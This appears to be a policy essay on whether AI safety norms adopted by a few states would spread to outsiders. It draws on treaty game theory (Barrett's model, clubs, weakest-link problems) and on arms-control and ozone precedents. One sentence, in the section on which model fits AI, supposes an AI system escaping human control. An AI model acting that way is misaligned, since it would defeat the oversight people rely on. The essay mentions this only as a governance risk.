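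A government that emulates others adopts a policy because its peers or respected experts treat it as proper, and may do so long before it can carry the policy out. Strang and Chang found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose only in the developed ones. A country with no AI industry might emulate others by enacting a compute threshold.

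Suppose ten states adopt A and B's safety test over five years. The table shows how the kinds of evidence that Simmons and colleagues recommend would apply to this case.

| Explanation | Who adopts early | What else one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | States that depend on A or B for chips, loans or protection | A or B asked for the test, and refusal had a price |
| Competition | States that compete for the same customers and data centres | Buyers preferred tested models, and local firms lobbied for the rule |
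| Learning | States with good access to the early results | Adoptions rose after the test caught a dangerous model |
| Emulation | States with shared culture or officials in the same expert networks | Results made little difference, and some adopters could not run the test |
| Independent choice | States with the same problem at home | Each law followed a domestic event, whatever other states had done |

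In real cases, several influences can act at once. The IMF's economists try to persuade borrowers while its officials set conditions, so a borrower that liberalises may be convinced, complying, or both. A might likewise sell chips to D on condition that D adopts the test, and also train D's regulators to run it. The studies in the collection separate such influences using statistics on many countries over many years. AI rules are too few and too recent for that, so for now the better evidence probably comes from drafts with borrowed wording, minutes of meetings, and the testimony of officials.

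A state's reason for copying a rule probably also affects how long it keeps the rule. If D adopted a rule to get chips, it may drop the rule as soon as it can buy chips elsewhere. D would probably keep a rule that it adopted because the test had caught something dangerous, even after losing a supplier.

### Copying with changes

Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, argues that states more often adapt a foreign norm to fit what they already believe and do than adopt or reject it outright. In this process, which he calls localisation, local leaders borrow an idea, connect it with an existing norm and remove the parts that do not fit. They are most likely to do this when their own norms are strong but seem inadequate to a new problem, when the people promoting the idea at home do not look like agents of a foreign power, and when the idea would add to the standing of existing institutions.

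His two cases concern the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members have long refused to interfere in each other's internal affairs. In the early 1990s ASEAN considered a European idea called common security, under which states seek safety with their rivals instead of against them. The idea was reworked as "cooperative security" and led ASEAN to hold formal security talks and anchor a new security institution for the wider region. In the late 1990s a second proposal would have let members get involved in each other's domestic problems when these crossed borders. It conflicted directly with non-interference and produced only some weak policy instruments.

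A state that uses a norm's language has not necessarily localised the norm. David Capie makes this point about the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that states must protect their populations from atrocities. Some Southeast Asian governments have used its vocabulary, but he finds few signs that local actors are driving its acceptance.

C might localise promise (b) by giving the safety test to its telecommunications regulator, dropping the questions about biological weapons and adding a check for content its government forbids. C would then have a test at the same compute threshold and could fairly claim to follow international practice, but A would learn little from C's results. Measuring how far an AI safety norm has spread therefore requires comparing what the tests look for as well as which countries require them. Some changes are harmless or even useful, since local officials may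 be willing to enforce a rule they helped to design.

### Why it can pay to stay outside

Research on norms explains fairly well why states join in. To explain why they stay out, economists start with the public good, which benefits everyone, including those who did not contribute to it. Members can keep outsiders from benefiting from a club good.

The standard model of a treaty that supplies a public good comes from the economist Scott Barrett. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out a simple version. Each of N identical states decides whether to restrain itself. In environmental treaties restraint means cutting pollution, and for AI it might mean making developers stop for a safety test. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, including that one, a benefit b. If s states restrain themselves, each of them gets sb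 − c and each of the others gets sb.

In the model, b is less than c, so no state gains by acting alone, and c is less than Nb, so every state gains if all of them act. An agreement is stable, or self-enforcing, when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. With these payoffs, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number k for which kb is at least c.

Take ten states, with b = 3 and c = 10.

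| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

The agreement is stable with four members. Each of them stays because if one left, the remaining three would lose by continuing and would give up too, leaving the state that left with 0 instead of 2. A fifth state has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 12 to 5. An agreement among all ten would not last either, since any one member could leave while the other nine carried on, and get 27 instead of 20.

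The outsiders in this model may agree with the norm completely, but they stay out because they receive its benefits anyway. The four members produce a total gain of 80, out of a possible 200, and 72 of it goes to the six states that did nothing. Every state would prefer to be one of those six, and the model does not determine which states become members.

Less obviously, more states join when restraint is a greater burden. If c rises to 25, the stable number of members rises to nine, but even full cooperation would give each state only 5. If c falls to 4, full cooperation would give each state 26, but only two states join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, adds that the number of countries that can sustain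 full cooperation depends on the problem, and may be fewer than three or as many as 200.

The model also assumes that members can see immediately, and at no cost, whether the others comply. McEvoy and Stranlund drop this assumption and have each member pay for an inspectorate that can fine cheats. If inspections cost each member 3 in the example, restraint effectively costs 13, and the stable number of members rises from four to five. Inspections therefore increase membership where an agreement forms, but they also make some agreements not worth having. Inspectors' mistakes raise the cost further. If the chance of wrongly accusing an honest member and the chance of clearing a cheat add up to 100% or more, no fine will make anyone comply.

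There are good reasons not to take the numbers literally. States are not identical, and they meet repeatedly, so a large agreement could survive if each member believed that its departure would bring down the rest, although the others might well prefer to continue. A laboratory experiment on a repeated version of the model gave very limited support to the prediction that higher costs bring in more participants. Real treaties also often have more signatories than the theory allows. *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) offers one explanation. Politicians want future governments to behave responsibly but are tempted to overspend while in office, so they use treaties to bind their successors. In the paper's model, this raises the number of signatories, especially in unstable and polarised countries.

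VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that with a large number of countries, Barrett's result still holds when there are two agreements. This suggests that two rival groups, say one around the United States and one around China, may not bring in more states between them than a single agreement would.

### A benefit that only members receive

An agreement can attract outsiders by offering a benefit, e, that only members receive. In the example, without e, a state that leaves the full group of ten saves the cost of 10 but loses the benefit of 3 from its own participation, so it gains 7. Full membership becomes stable once e is at least c − b, which here is 7. Each member then gets 20 + 7 = 27, the same as a state that leaves. If e is any larger, a state that leaves is worse off.

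William Nordhaus applied this idea to the climate in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated fifteen regions of the world with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions much was stable. At the lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few per cent brought in most or all of the regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. In the simple model, too, e has to grow as states give up more by showing restraint.

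*Earth stewardship* compares Nordhaus's proposal to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties threatened to restrict trade with outsiders. According to the paper, such measures turn a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which states will do their part as long as most others do.

Suppose the benefit of joining grows with the club, since access to the markets of nine countries is worth more than access to the markets of two. If e is 1 for every state already in the club, an outsider loses 3 by joining a club of four, breaks even by joining a club of seven and gains by joining a club of eight. A small club would stay small, but a club that reached eight members would soon include everyone. The same arithmetic works if e is approval instead of trade, which may explain the cascades that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. It also suggests that the tipping point depends on what membership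 is worth and need not be near a third of states.

For AI, the obvious members-only benefits are chips, access to the best models and early warnings of accidents. Withholding these from outsiders has drawbacks that tariffs do not. A large economy that taxes imports at least collects the revenue, while a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. And if a member doesn't warn an outsider about a spreading cyberattack, the attack may reach the member through the outsider.

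The benefit also has to depend on how members behave after they join. Otherwise, D could join, buy its chips and keep hosting secret training runs. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes incentives to accept a demanding commitment, to stay in the treaty and to comply with it, and proposes a club in which refunds from a common fund provide all three. An AI club that checked its members only when they joined would give states an incentive to accept the commitment, but little incentive to stay or comply.

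### When one outsider is enough

In Barrett's model every act of restraint helps a little, but in a weakest-link problem protection depends on the least careful actor. While countries were trying to eradicate smallpox, for example, a single country that still had the disease could reinfect the others.

In a variant of this example, each of the ten states still gives up 10 by restraining itself, but gets protection worth 30 only if all ten do so. Full compliance still leaves each state with a net gain of 20. If only nine comply, each of the nine loses 10, while the tenth state gets 0. Under Barrett's assumptions, the same nine would each have gained 17.

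No state has an incentive to free-ride on the full group, because a state that left would save 10 and lose 30. The difficulty is trust, since restraint makes sense for a state only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that all nine others will comply. If the others decide independently, each has to be about 89% likely to comply, or nearly 99% in a group of a hundred states.

A minimum-participation clause lets a state ratify early without risk, because the treaty takes effect only after all ten states have ratified it. If any state holds out, none has to act and each gets 0, compared with 20 each if all ten ratify. The clause is less convincing under Barrett's original assumptions, where nine states could still get 17 each by going ahead without the tenth. The tenth would expect them to drop the clause and would wait for them to do so. In the weakest-link case, the nine gain nothing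 by going ahead, so the tenth can't expect them to drop the clause.

But the clause gives every state a veto. Suppose D thinks the danger is exaggerated and values protection at only 5. It would lose 5 by joining, so it refuses, and the treaty fails. The others would gain 20 each and could easily compensate D, but D would know this and could ask for far more than 5. The clause also counts ratifications, which are public, so it gives no protection against a state that ratifies and then cheats in secret.

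Many problems lie between the two models. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes one in which crossing a threshold brings disaster, and only the large emitters have to act to prevent it. Each large emitter then has good reason to act if it expects the others to. Experiments suggest people cooperate fairly well in games like this when they can talk and watch each other, but badly when they don't know where the threshold is.

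*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* compares two sets of such experiments and suggests that uncertainty about the threshold may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of its value before groups act in time. Knowledge of AI is nowhere near that precise. Even if everyone agreed on which capabilities were dangerous, nobody could say within 30% how much training compute would produce them, because compute is such a rough guide to capability.

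### Which model fits AI?

Whether a norm spreads to outsiders depends on the risk it addresses. Careless developers cause accidents such as power grid failures or cyberattacks that run out of control, and each state that makes its developers test their models reduces the number of accidents. This is close to Barrett's model. Some of this testing may be worthwhile for a state acting alone, because its own power grid is often the first to suffer. Where a state's own benefit from testing (b) is greater than the cost (c), it has reason to act without any agreement, and the most useful thing other states can do is share what they know about good tests.

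If only two states have developers that matter, Barrett's model predicts a stable agreement between them. With N = 2, the conditions of the dilemma require c to be between b and 2b, so the stable number is always two. Each state restrains itself because the other would stop doing so if it did not. This supports starting with the two leading AI countries, as long as each can see what the other is doing. This result no longer holds once a third country can train comparable models, since the first two might keep restraining themselves while the third does not.

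The theft or public release of a dangerous model looks more like a weakest-link problem. If a model can help a terrorist design a pathogen, one country that lets a developer publish the model's weights can undo every other country's precautions, because copies would be available everywhere and nobody could recall them. Some people think a system that escapes human control would pose the same problem, although experts disagree about how likely such an escape is and whether one such system could overwhelm everyone's defences.

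Even here, a partial agreement is worth more than the pure weakest-link model implies. If the outsiders are a year behind, the members' restraint delays the dangerous model by up to a year, which gives governments time to stockpile vaccines or repair vulnerable software. The agreement's value depends on how far behind the best outsider is. Chinese models have trailed American ones by roughly seven months, so American restraint alone would cause a delay of about that length, or less if Chinese developers learn from American models and slow down when those do.

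Neither model includes rivalry. In both, a state considers only what it gives up and how well it is protected, and it loses nothing merely because another state gets ahead. For governments that see AI as a source of military power, how much a state loses by restraint depends on who else is restrained, and an outsider catching up is itself a harm. This may be why the people Qian asked in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. Rivalry makes agreements that leave out a few states less stable than one would expect from Barrett's numbers, because members have more reason to leave as the outsiders improve.

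### Must a wide agreement be shallow?

An agreement can attract many members by requiring little of them. Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states mostly comply with environmental treaties that lack formal enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was not a real concern. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply so well because, without enforcement, they agree only to shallow commitments. McEvoy and Stranlund cite the two views as opposite ends of a continuing debate.

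In the model, suppose negotiators weaken the safety test until a state that runs it loses 0.4 and gains 0.5. Every state would then run the test even without an agreement, so all ten could sign and comply without changing what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later argued that the order in which states join also matters, because a treaty that includes everyone from the start has to suit its least willing members. In their view, states that want deep cooperation should begin with a small group and admit others once they are ready to accept the same terms.

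In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must accept the same standard. A treaty that sets different standards for different members can admit a reluctant state at a lower standard without weakening anyone else's. For example, A and B could make their developers pause for an independent test, while eight other states only required developers to test their own models and publish the results. Those eight might then do somewhat more than before, and no state would do less.

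Gilligan's answer works well where every act of restraint helps a little, but much less well for a weakest-link problem, where the lowest standard determines how safe everyone is. If a developer can move a training run from A to one of the eight, the strict test in A may just push the run abroad. A wide agreement with unequal duties is therefore a reasonable aim for accidents, but for the release of dangerous models it could leave A and B with most of the burden and little protection, unless the eight at least promised to turn away developers who were avoiding the test.

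Judging whether an agreement is shallow requires estimating what its members would have done without it, for example by comparing them with similar outsiders before and after it took effect. The number of members and their record of compliance are not enough. If developers in all ten states had been running the same tests the year before, even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the agreement had made anyone safer.

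## What happened to outsiders when a few states limited their weapons?

When a few states limited their weapons, some outside governments copied the limits, some ignored them, and some took advantage of them, as five cases show.

| Limit | Who began it | Who joined | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 125 parties today | France, China |
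| Bans on chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | States at a conference in Geneva | 193 parties to the 1993 convention | Egypt, Israel, North Korea; Syria until 2013 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Canada, Norway, Austria and others | About 165 parties at its peak | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | The United States | 37 states by 2024 | Russia, China, India |
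| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Only the Soviet Union's successors | China and every other state with such missiles |

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares many historical attempts to limit weapons. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a limit tends to hold if states find the weapon more horrible than useful and the limit is practicable. A limit is practicable if it is clear, states can comply with it and check on each other, and few states have to cooperate. Most of these conditions also affect outsiders' behavior, but outsiders have made no promise, so something else has to restrain them.

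### Nuclear tests above ground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued about a nuclear test ban for eight years, mostly over inspections. Inspections mattered because instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed leaving underground tests out. The negotiators then finished the treaty within ten days.

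The Partial Test Ban Treaty therefore covers only the atmosphere, outer space and the seas, where both sides thought they could already detect tests from a distance. The treaty has no inspectors, and its parties rely on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring devices such as satellites, aircraft and seismometers, according to Corden's article on the later comprehensive ban. The three founders went on testing underground for decades.

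Membership in the 1963 Test Ban Treaty grew quickly, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 125 parties today. Most gave up nothing by joining, since they had no nuclear weapons to test, but they also gained little influence over the treaty's terms. The text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, gives each of the three founders a veto over amendments. When six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed in 1988 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear it would block the change.

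France and China never signed the treaty, and both kept testing in the atmosphere. CEA (2026), the French atomic energy commission, counts 46 atmospheric tests in French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. *China's Nuclear Tests*, a list on the website Atomic Archive, gives 23 Chinese tests above ground, the first in 1964. Together, the two countries carried out 69 such tests after the treaty took effect.

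French testing had complicated an earlier attempt at restraint. The three powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that more French tests might compel it to resume its own. It resumed that September, although the U.S. Department of State points out that France had not tested since the warning. French testing may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause, but the Soviet government could use that excuse only because France was outside the moratorium.

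In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests. They were parties to the treaty but France was not, so they argued that the tests violated general international law. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June 1973 the Court ordered France, while the case was pending, to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia (International Court of Justice, 1974). France held two more series of tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974.

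During 1974 France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests became less qualified. In June the president's office announced that France would be able to test underground once that summer's series of tests was over. A note to New Zealand added that the summer's tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last in the atmosphere. In July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing dropped that qualification when he told a press conference that they would be the last. In October his defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed when someone remarked that he had left out the qualifying phrase.

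Australia was not satisfied before the October statement. In September the French foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year. The next day Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that France was "still reserving to itself the right to carry out atmospheric nuclear tests". But in December 1974 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself. The Court said a public statement creates a legal duty if the state intends to be bound by it, even if the statement is not in writing, the state gets nothing in return and no other state accepts it. The Court said it would interpret such statements restrictively, since they limit a state's freedom, but it found the French ones clear enough. The president could speak for France, he had addressed the whole world, and France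 had to assume that other states might rely on what he said. The Court added that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

The Court said there was nothing left to decide because Australia and New Zealand had in effect got what they wanted, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been illegal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, suggests that a majority might have found that the treaty had created no customary rule binding on states that had not signed it. The duty France acquired in 1974 came entirely from its own statements and covered only what it had promised in them. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

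It is harder to say why France stopped. The Cove, an Australian Army website, credits growing international pressure, and there is some evidence of pressure before the lawsuit. The Press (1971) of New Zealand reported that when France cancelled tests in 1971, the newspaper *Le Monde* said the real reason was fear of losing markets for arms and other goods in South America. France itself gave a technical reason for stopping, which was that it had learned to continue its programme underground. It showed no respect for the treaty itself, which it regarded as a misleading and ineffective route to disarmament, according to *No test assurance*, an October 1974 report by New Zealand's press agency, NZPA.

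Probably both explanations are partly right. Protests made it harder for France to keep testing in the atmosphere, and underground testing let it stop without giving up anything it considered essential. China also stopped, without facing a lawsuit. It held its last atmospheric test in 1980, and in March 1986 its premier, Zhao Ziyang, announced that there would be no more, according to Fieldhouse and Norris in *Nuclear explosions*, a chapter of a 1987 yearbook on armaments. Neither country has joined the treaty, but France conformed 11 years after it and China 17 years after, by which time both had tested hydrogen bombs.

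Outsiders' nuclear tests were as easy to detect as members' tests, because fallout drifts across borders and anyone can measure it. A secret training run in D would leave no such trace. If A and B limited only what they could detect from a distance, as the founders did in 1963, they would have to drop most of promise (b), and developers could continue doing whatever the agreement no longer covered.

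### Chemical weapons and Syria

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits using poison gas in war, but not making or storing it. Many states that joined, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to use gas against any state that had not joined or that used it first. Between those states, the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first. It gave outsiders no protection, so the norm was almost entirely confined to members.

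Membership in the 1925 Geneva Protocol was a poor predictor of whether a state would use gas. Italy was a party but used mustard gas in Ethiopia from 1935. Japan and the United States had both signed without ratifying. Japan used gas in China, while the United States did not use it in battle during the Second World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use it unless the country's enemies did first. Britain and Germany were both parties with large stocks, and neither used gas against the other's troops or cities.

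These cases fit Scharre and Lamberth's view that militaries at war fear reprisals more than disapproval. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind, while Britain, Germany and the United States could. But fear of reprisals cannot be the whole explanation. The 2022 CNAS version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, notes that even the threat of gas is useful, because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot. If usefulness were all that mattered, far more states would use gas, including against enemies that cannot respond.

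States and courts came to treat the ban on using chemical weapons as customary law that applies even in civil wars. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, extended the ban to possession, allowed no reservations to its main text and gave inspectors access to factories and storage sites. Almost every state has now joined it.

Syria had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors were already in the city, with the government's consent, to look into earlier allegations. They confirmed that the rockets carried sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who fired them. Customary international law already prohibited the attack, and any state could condemn it, but no one had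 the right to inspect Syria's stocks because Syria was outside the convention.

The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then proposed that it give up its chemical weapons, and on 14 September Syria applied to join the convention. Russia and the United States agreed on a timetable the same day. The UN Security Council made it binding two weeks later, and inspectors began work in October. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014 the last of the declared stock had left the country by ship.

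The threat of force, and Russia's wish to prevent air strikes, explain the timing much better than any change in the Syrian government's views. The norm still mattered because it helps explain why the United States made the threat. By then the war had killed about 100,000 people, most of them with conventional weapons, and none of those deaths had brought the United States so close to attacking. The norm affected Syria mainly by influencing a government strong enough to coerce it.

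Syria also didn't fully comply after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, concluded that the government had used sarin again in April 2017. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might be connected with chemical weapons. Inspections therefore eliminated a large stock that strikes might have missed or scattered, but inspectors didn't find the whole programme, even though Syria was under unusual scrutiny.

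### Landmines

Canada, Norway, Austria and other states, strongly encouraged by campaigners, wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. They gave up on UN talks in which any state could block a decision and negotiated separately. The resulting treaty bans using, making, storing and transferring these mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed it, but the largest military powers stayed out.

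Outsiders changed their trade in landmines the most. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's own research publication, lists at least nine outsiders with formal export moratoriums, including China, India, Russia and the United States. Legal sales between governments had almost disappeared by the end of the 1990s. Production changed less. More than fifty states once made landmines, and about forty have stopped, including a few outsiders such as Egypt and Israel. About a dozen states still make them or keep the right to do so.

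Where their armies felt threatened, outsiders changed their use of mines least. India and Pakistan laid large minefields along their border in 2001 and 2002. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

The treaty cannot have caused all of the restraint in trade. The American moratorium on exports began in 1992, five years before the treaty, though concern about civilian victims motivated both. Mines are also cheap, so exporters gave up little income, and a state with millions of them in storage could stop production without weakening its army. This suggests that disapproval can change what outsiders do when they give up little by showing restraint. Even the restraint in trade was not permanent. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty.

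In 2025 five members decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their defence needs. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation. Several parties dispute its right to do so, because the treaty says that a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

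Russia, which never joined, thus influenced the members more than they influenced it. About 160 states remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But most of them have no hostile neighbour and little use for mines, so their membership doesn't show that the norm would survive a serious threat. The withdrawals also count against the idea that a norm becomes safe once people take it for granted. Lithuania left after more than 20 years as a member, though Finland and Poland had been members for only about 13.

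### Destructive tests against satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from Earth and hit a satellite. The fragments can stay in orbit for years and destroy other satellites. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, and Russia's test in November 2021 produced about 1,500. After the Russian test, astronauts on the International Space Station took shelter in their escape craft.

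Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same promise within about six months. By 2024, 37 states had made it, including every member of the European Union. Each state makes the promise separately, so there is no treaty and no body to enforce it. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the promise. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

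Four states have destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile: the United States, China, India and Russia. Only the United States has promised not to conduct such tests again. The other 36 states that made the promise gave up something that none of them had done and most could not do. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, one critical state has joined and three have not. The 155 votes in favour are therefore misleading, although votes may eventually make a test more embarrassing.

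No state carried out such a test in the first three years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. States carried out four tests from 2007 to 2021, including an American interception in 2008 that Washington described as a safety measure. If tests occurred at random at that rate, a three-year gap would occur about 45% of the time even if the pledge had no effect. No tests took place between 2008 and 2019. The three outsiders also have other reasons to hold back, since fragments threaten their satellites too and each has already shown that its missile works.

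Russia and China object that the pledge bans a kind of test and not the weapon. They prefer their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States has long rejected as impossible to verify. They are partly right, because the United States had already tested its missile and gave up little, and a state can keep practising by aiming at an empty point in space. But the pledge's narrow wording makes it easier to verify than their draft. Any country with good radar can see a cloud of new fragments, so the pledge needs no inspectors and outsiders can't easily hide a test.

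France's 1974 promise suggests that such a pledge might become legally binding if the government showed that it intended to be bound. The United States referred to a commitment in its statement, but it is doubtful that it meant a legal one. If C published its safety test as a pledge to the world, other governments would also have to judge whether C intended to be legally bound.

### Intermediate-range missiles

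The INF Treaty of 1987 is the closest precedent for an agreement between two rivals that does not bind other states. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and they inspected each other's sites until 2001. Russia and three other successor states took over the Soviet Union's duties. The treaty had no mechanism for adding any other states.

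China was not bound by the treaty and built many missiles of the type that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, estimated that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. Russia and the United States had invited all other states to give up such missiles in 2007, but China and the others declined. China had little reason to agree because it relied on these missiles far more than the United States did. American aircraft and ships could carry weapons of similar range without breaking the treaty.

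The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The official US reason was that Russia had tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres and then deployed it. The United States had first accused Russia publicly in 2014, and its NATO allies endorsed the charge in 2018. Russia denied it, said the missile's range was slightly under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of its own violations, including launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles.

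President Donald Trump named both Russia and China when he announced the withdrawal, but the timing suggests that Russia mattered more. The United States stayed in the treaty through about two decades of China's missile buildup and left only after five years of failed attempts to settle the dispute with Russia. European allies would also have been much less willing to accept a withdrawal aimed only at China.

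The United States' later actions suggest that it left the treaty partly because of China. Within three weeks of the treaty's end, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, its first deployment of that system abroad. If Russia had been the only concern, the United States might have worked harder to save the treaty, or at least waited longer before leaving.

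The two causes also overlap. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin complained that many other countries were acquiring these missiles while only Russia and the United States could not. If the American accusation is true, Russia may have cheated partly because of its neighbours' missiles, in which case outsiders helped cause both the violation and the withdrawal. The alleged violation seems to have been the immediate cause of the withdrawal, while China's growth made both parties less interested in repairing the treaty, for example through joint inspections of the disputed missile and launchers.

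CNAS counts the INF Treaty among limits that succeeded at least for a time, partly because so few countries had to cooperate. This seems right, since the treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for about 25 years. But needing only two countries helped only while the other countries with such missiles mattered little. An agreement between A and B on frontier models would start with the same advantage and could lose it much faster if a third country's developers caught up within a year or two.

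### What five chosen cases can and cannot show

These cases are worth comparing because they are well known and differ from one another, but they are a poor sample. They leave out agreements that collapsed in negotiation and limits so uncontroversial that few people wrote about them. Nobody can use them to estimate how often outsiders conform, let alone the odds that China would follow an American rule on AI or that the United States would follow a Chinese one.

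A single case can still disprove a general claim. France and China stopped atmospheric nuclear testing without joining the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so outsiders sometimes conform without becoming members. Membership doesn't guarantee compliance either, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The five European withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty show that a treaty can lose members after decades of gaining them.

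Finding causes is harder, because we can't observe the 1970s without the test ban. Comparing what the same outsider did in two related activities helps a little. France moved its tests underground but did not reduce its nuclear ambitions, which suggests that objections to fallout affected it more than objections to nuclear weapons. Likewise, outsiders restricted mine exports more than mine use. In both examples, they gave up the part that was easiest to give up. Disapproval with a limited effect could explain this, but so could a loss of interest in that part.

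How much a commitment seems to influence outsiders also depends on when one looks. In 1973 the test ban seemed to have had no influence on France and China, but by 1981 both had stopped testing in the atmosphere. The landmine treaty looked much stronger in 2020 than it does now. The anti-satellite pledge is only four years old, and every AI commitment so far is about as recent.

AI also differs from all five cases in ways that make analogies risky. Governments own missiles and nerve gas, and few private customers want either, whereas companies develop frontier AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people. An outsider that showed restraint would therefore lose money as well as military strength. On the other hand, customers' opinions may matter more to a data centre's owner than to an army, and a host country like D has no weapon to give up and only has to ask its tenants what they are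 doing.

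## How have clubs made outsiders follow their rules?

Members of arms agreements mostly influenced outsiders through disapproval alone, and occasionally through force. Trade and finance clubs have more leverage because their members control goods, banks or customers that outsiders need. Withholding these can make it costly to stay outside, as the model of members-only benefits predicts. But an outsider under this pressure may change its laws without changing its practice, or find another supplier.

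### Trade bans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their production and use of CFCs, at first by half. The early members included all the major producers, and ratification became universal in 2009, according to *An International Climate Success Story*, a summary by the Climate Leadership Council, an advocacy group.

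Factories in outside countries could have undone these cuts by selling CFCs to members. To prevent this, *Article 4*, published online by the UN Environment Programme, required each party to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1 January 1990. Later paragraphs added other chemicals. Parties also had to stop selling CFCs to non-parties and buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, including many electronics, but dropped the idea because customs officers had no practical way to recognise such goods. A non-party was exempt from the restrictions if the parties agreed that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied data to show it.

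The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 163 ratifications of the Montreal Protocol by 1997. It is hard to tell how many of these countries joined because of the trade restrictions, since many had other reasons. A fund paid poorer members' costs, and chemical companies soon sold affordable substitutes for CFCs.

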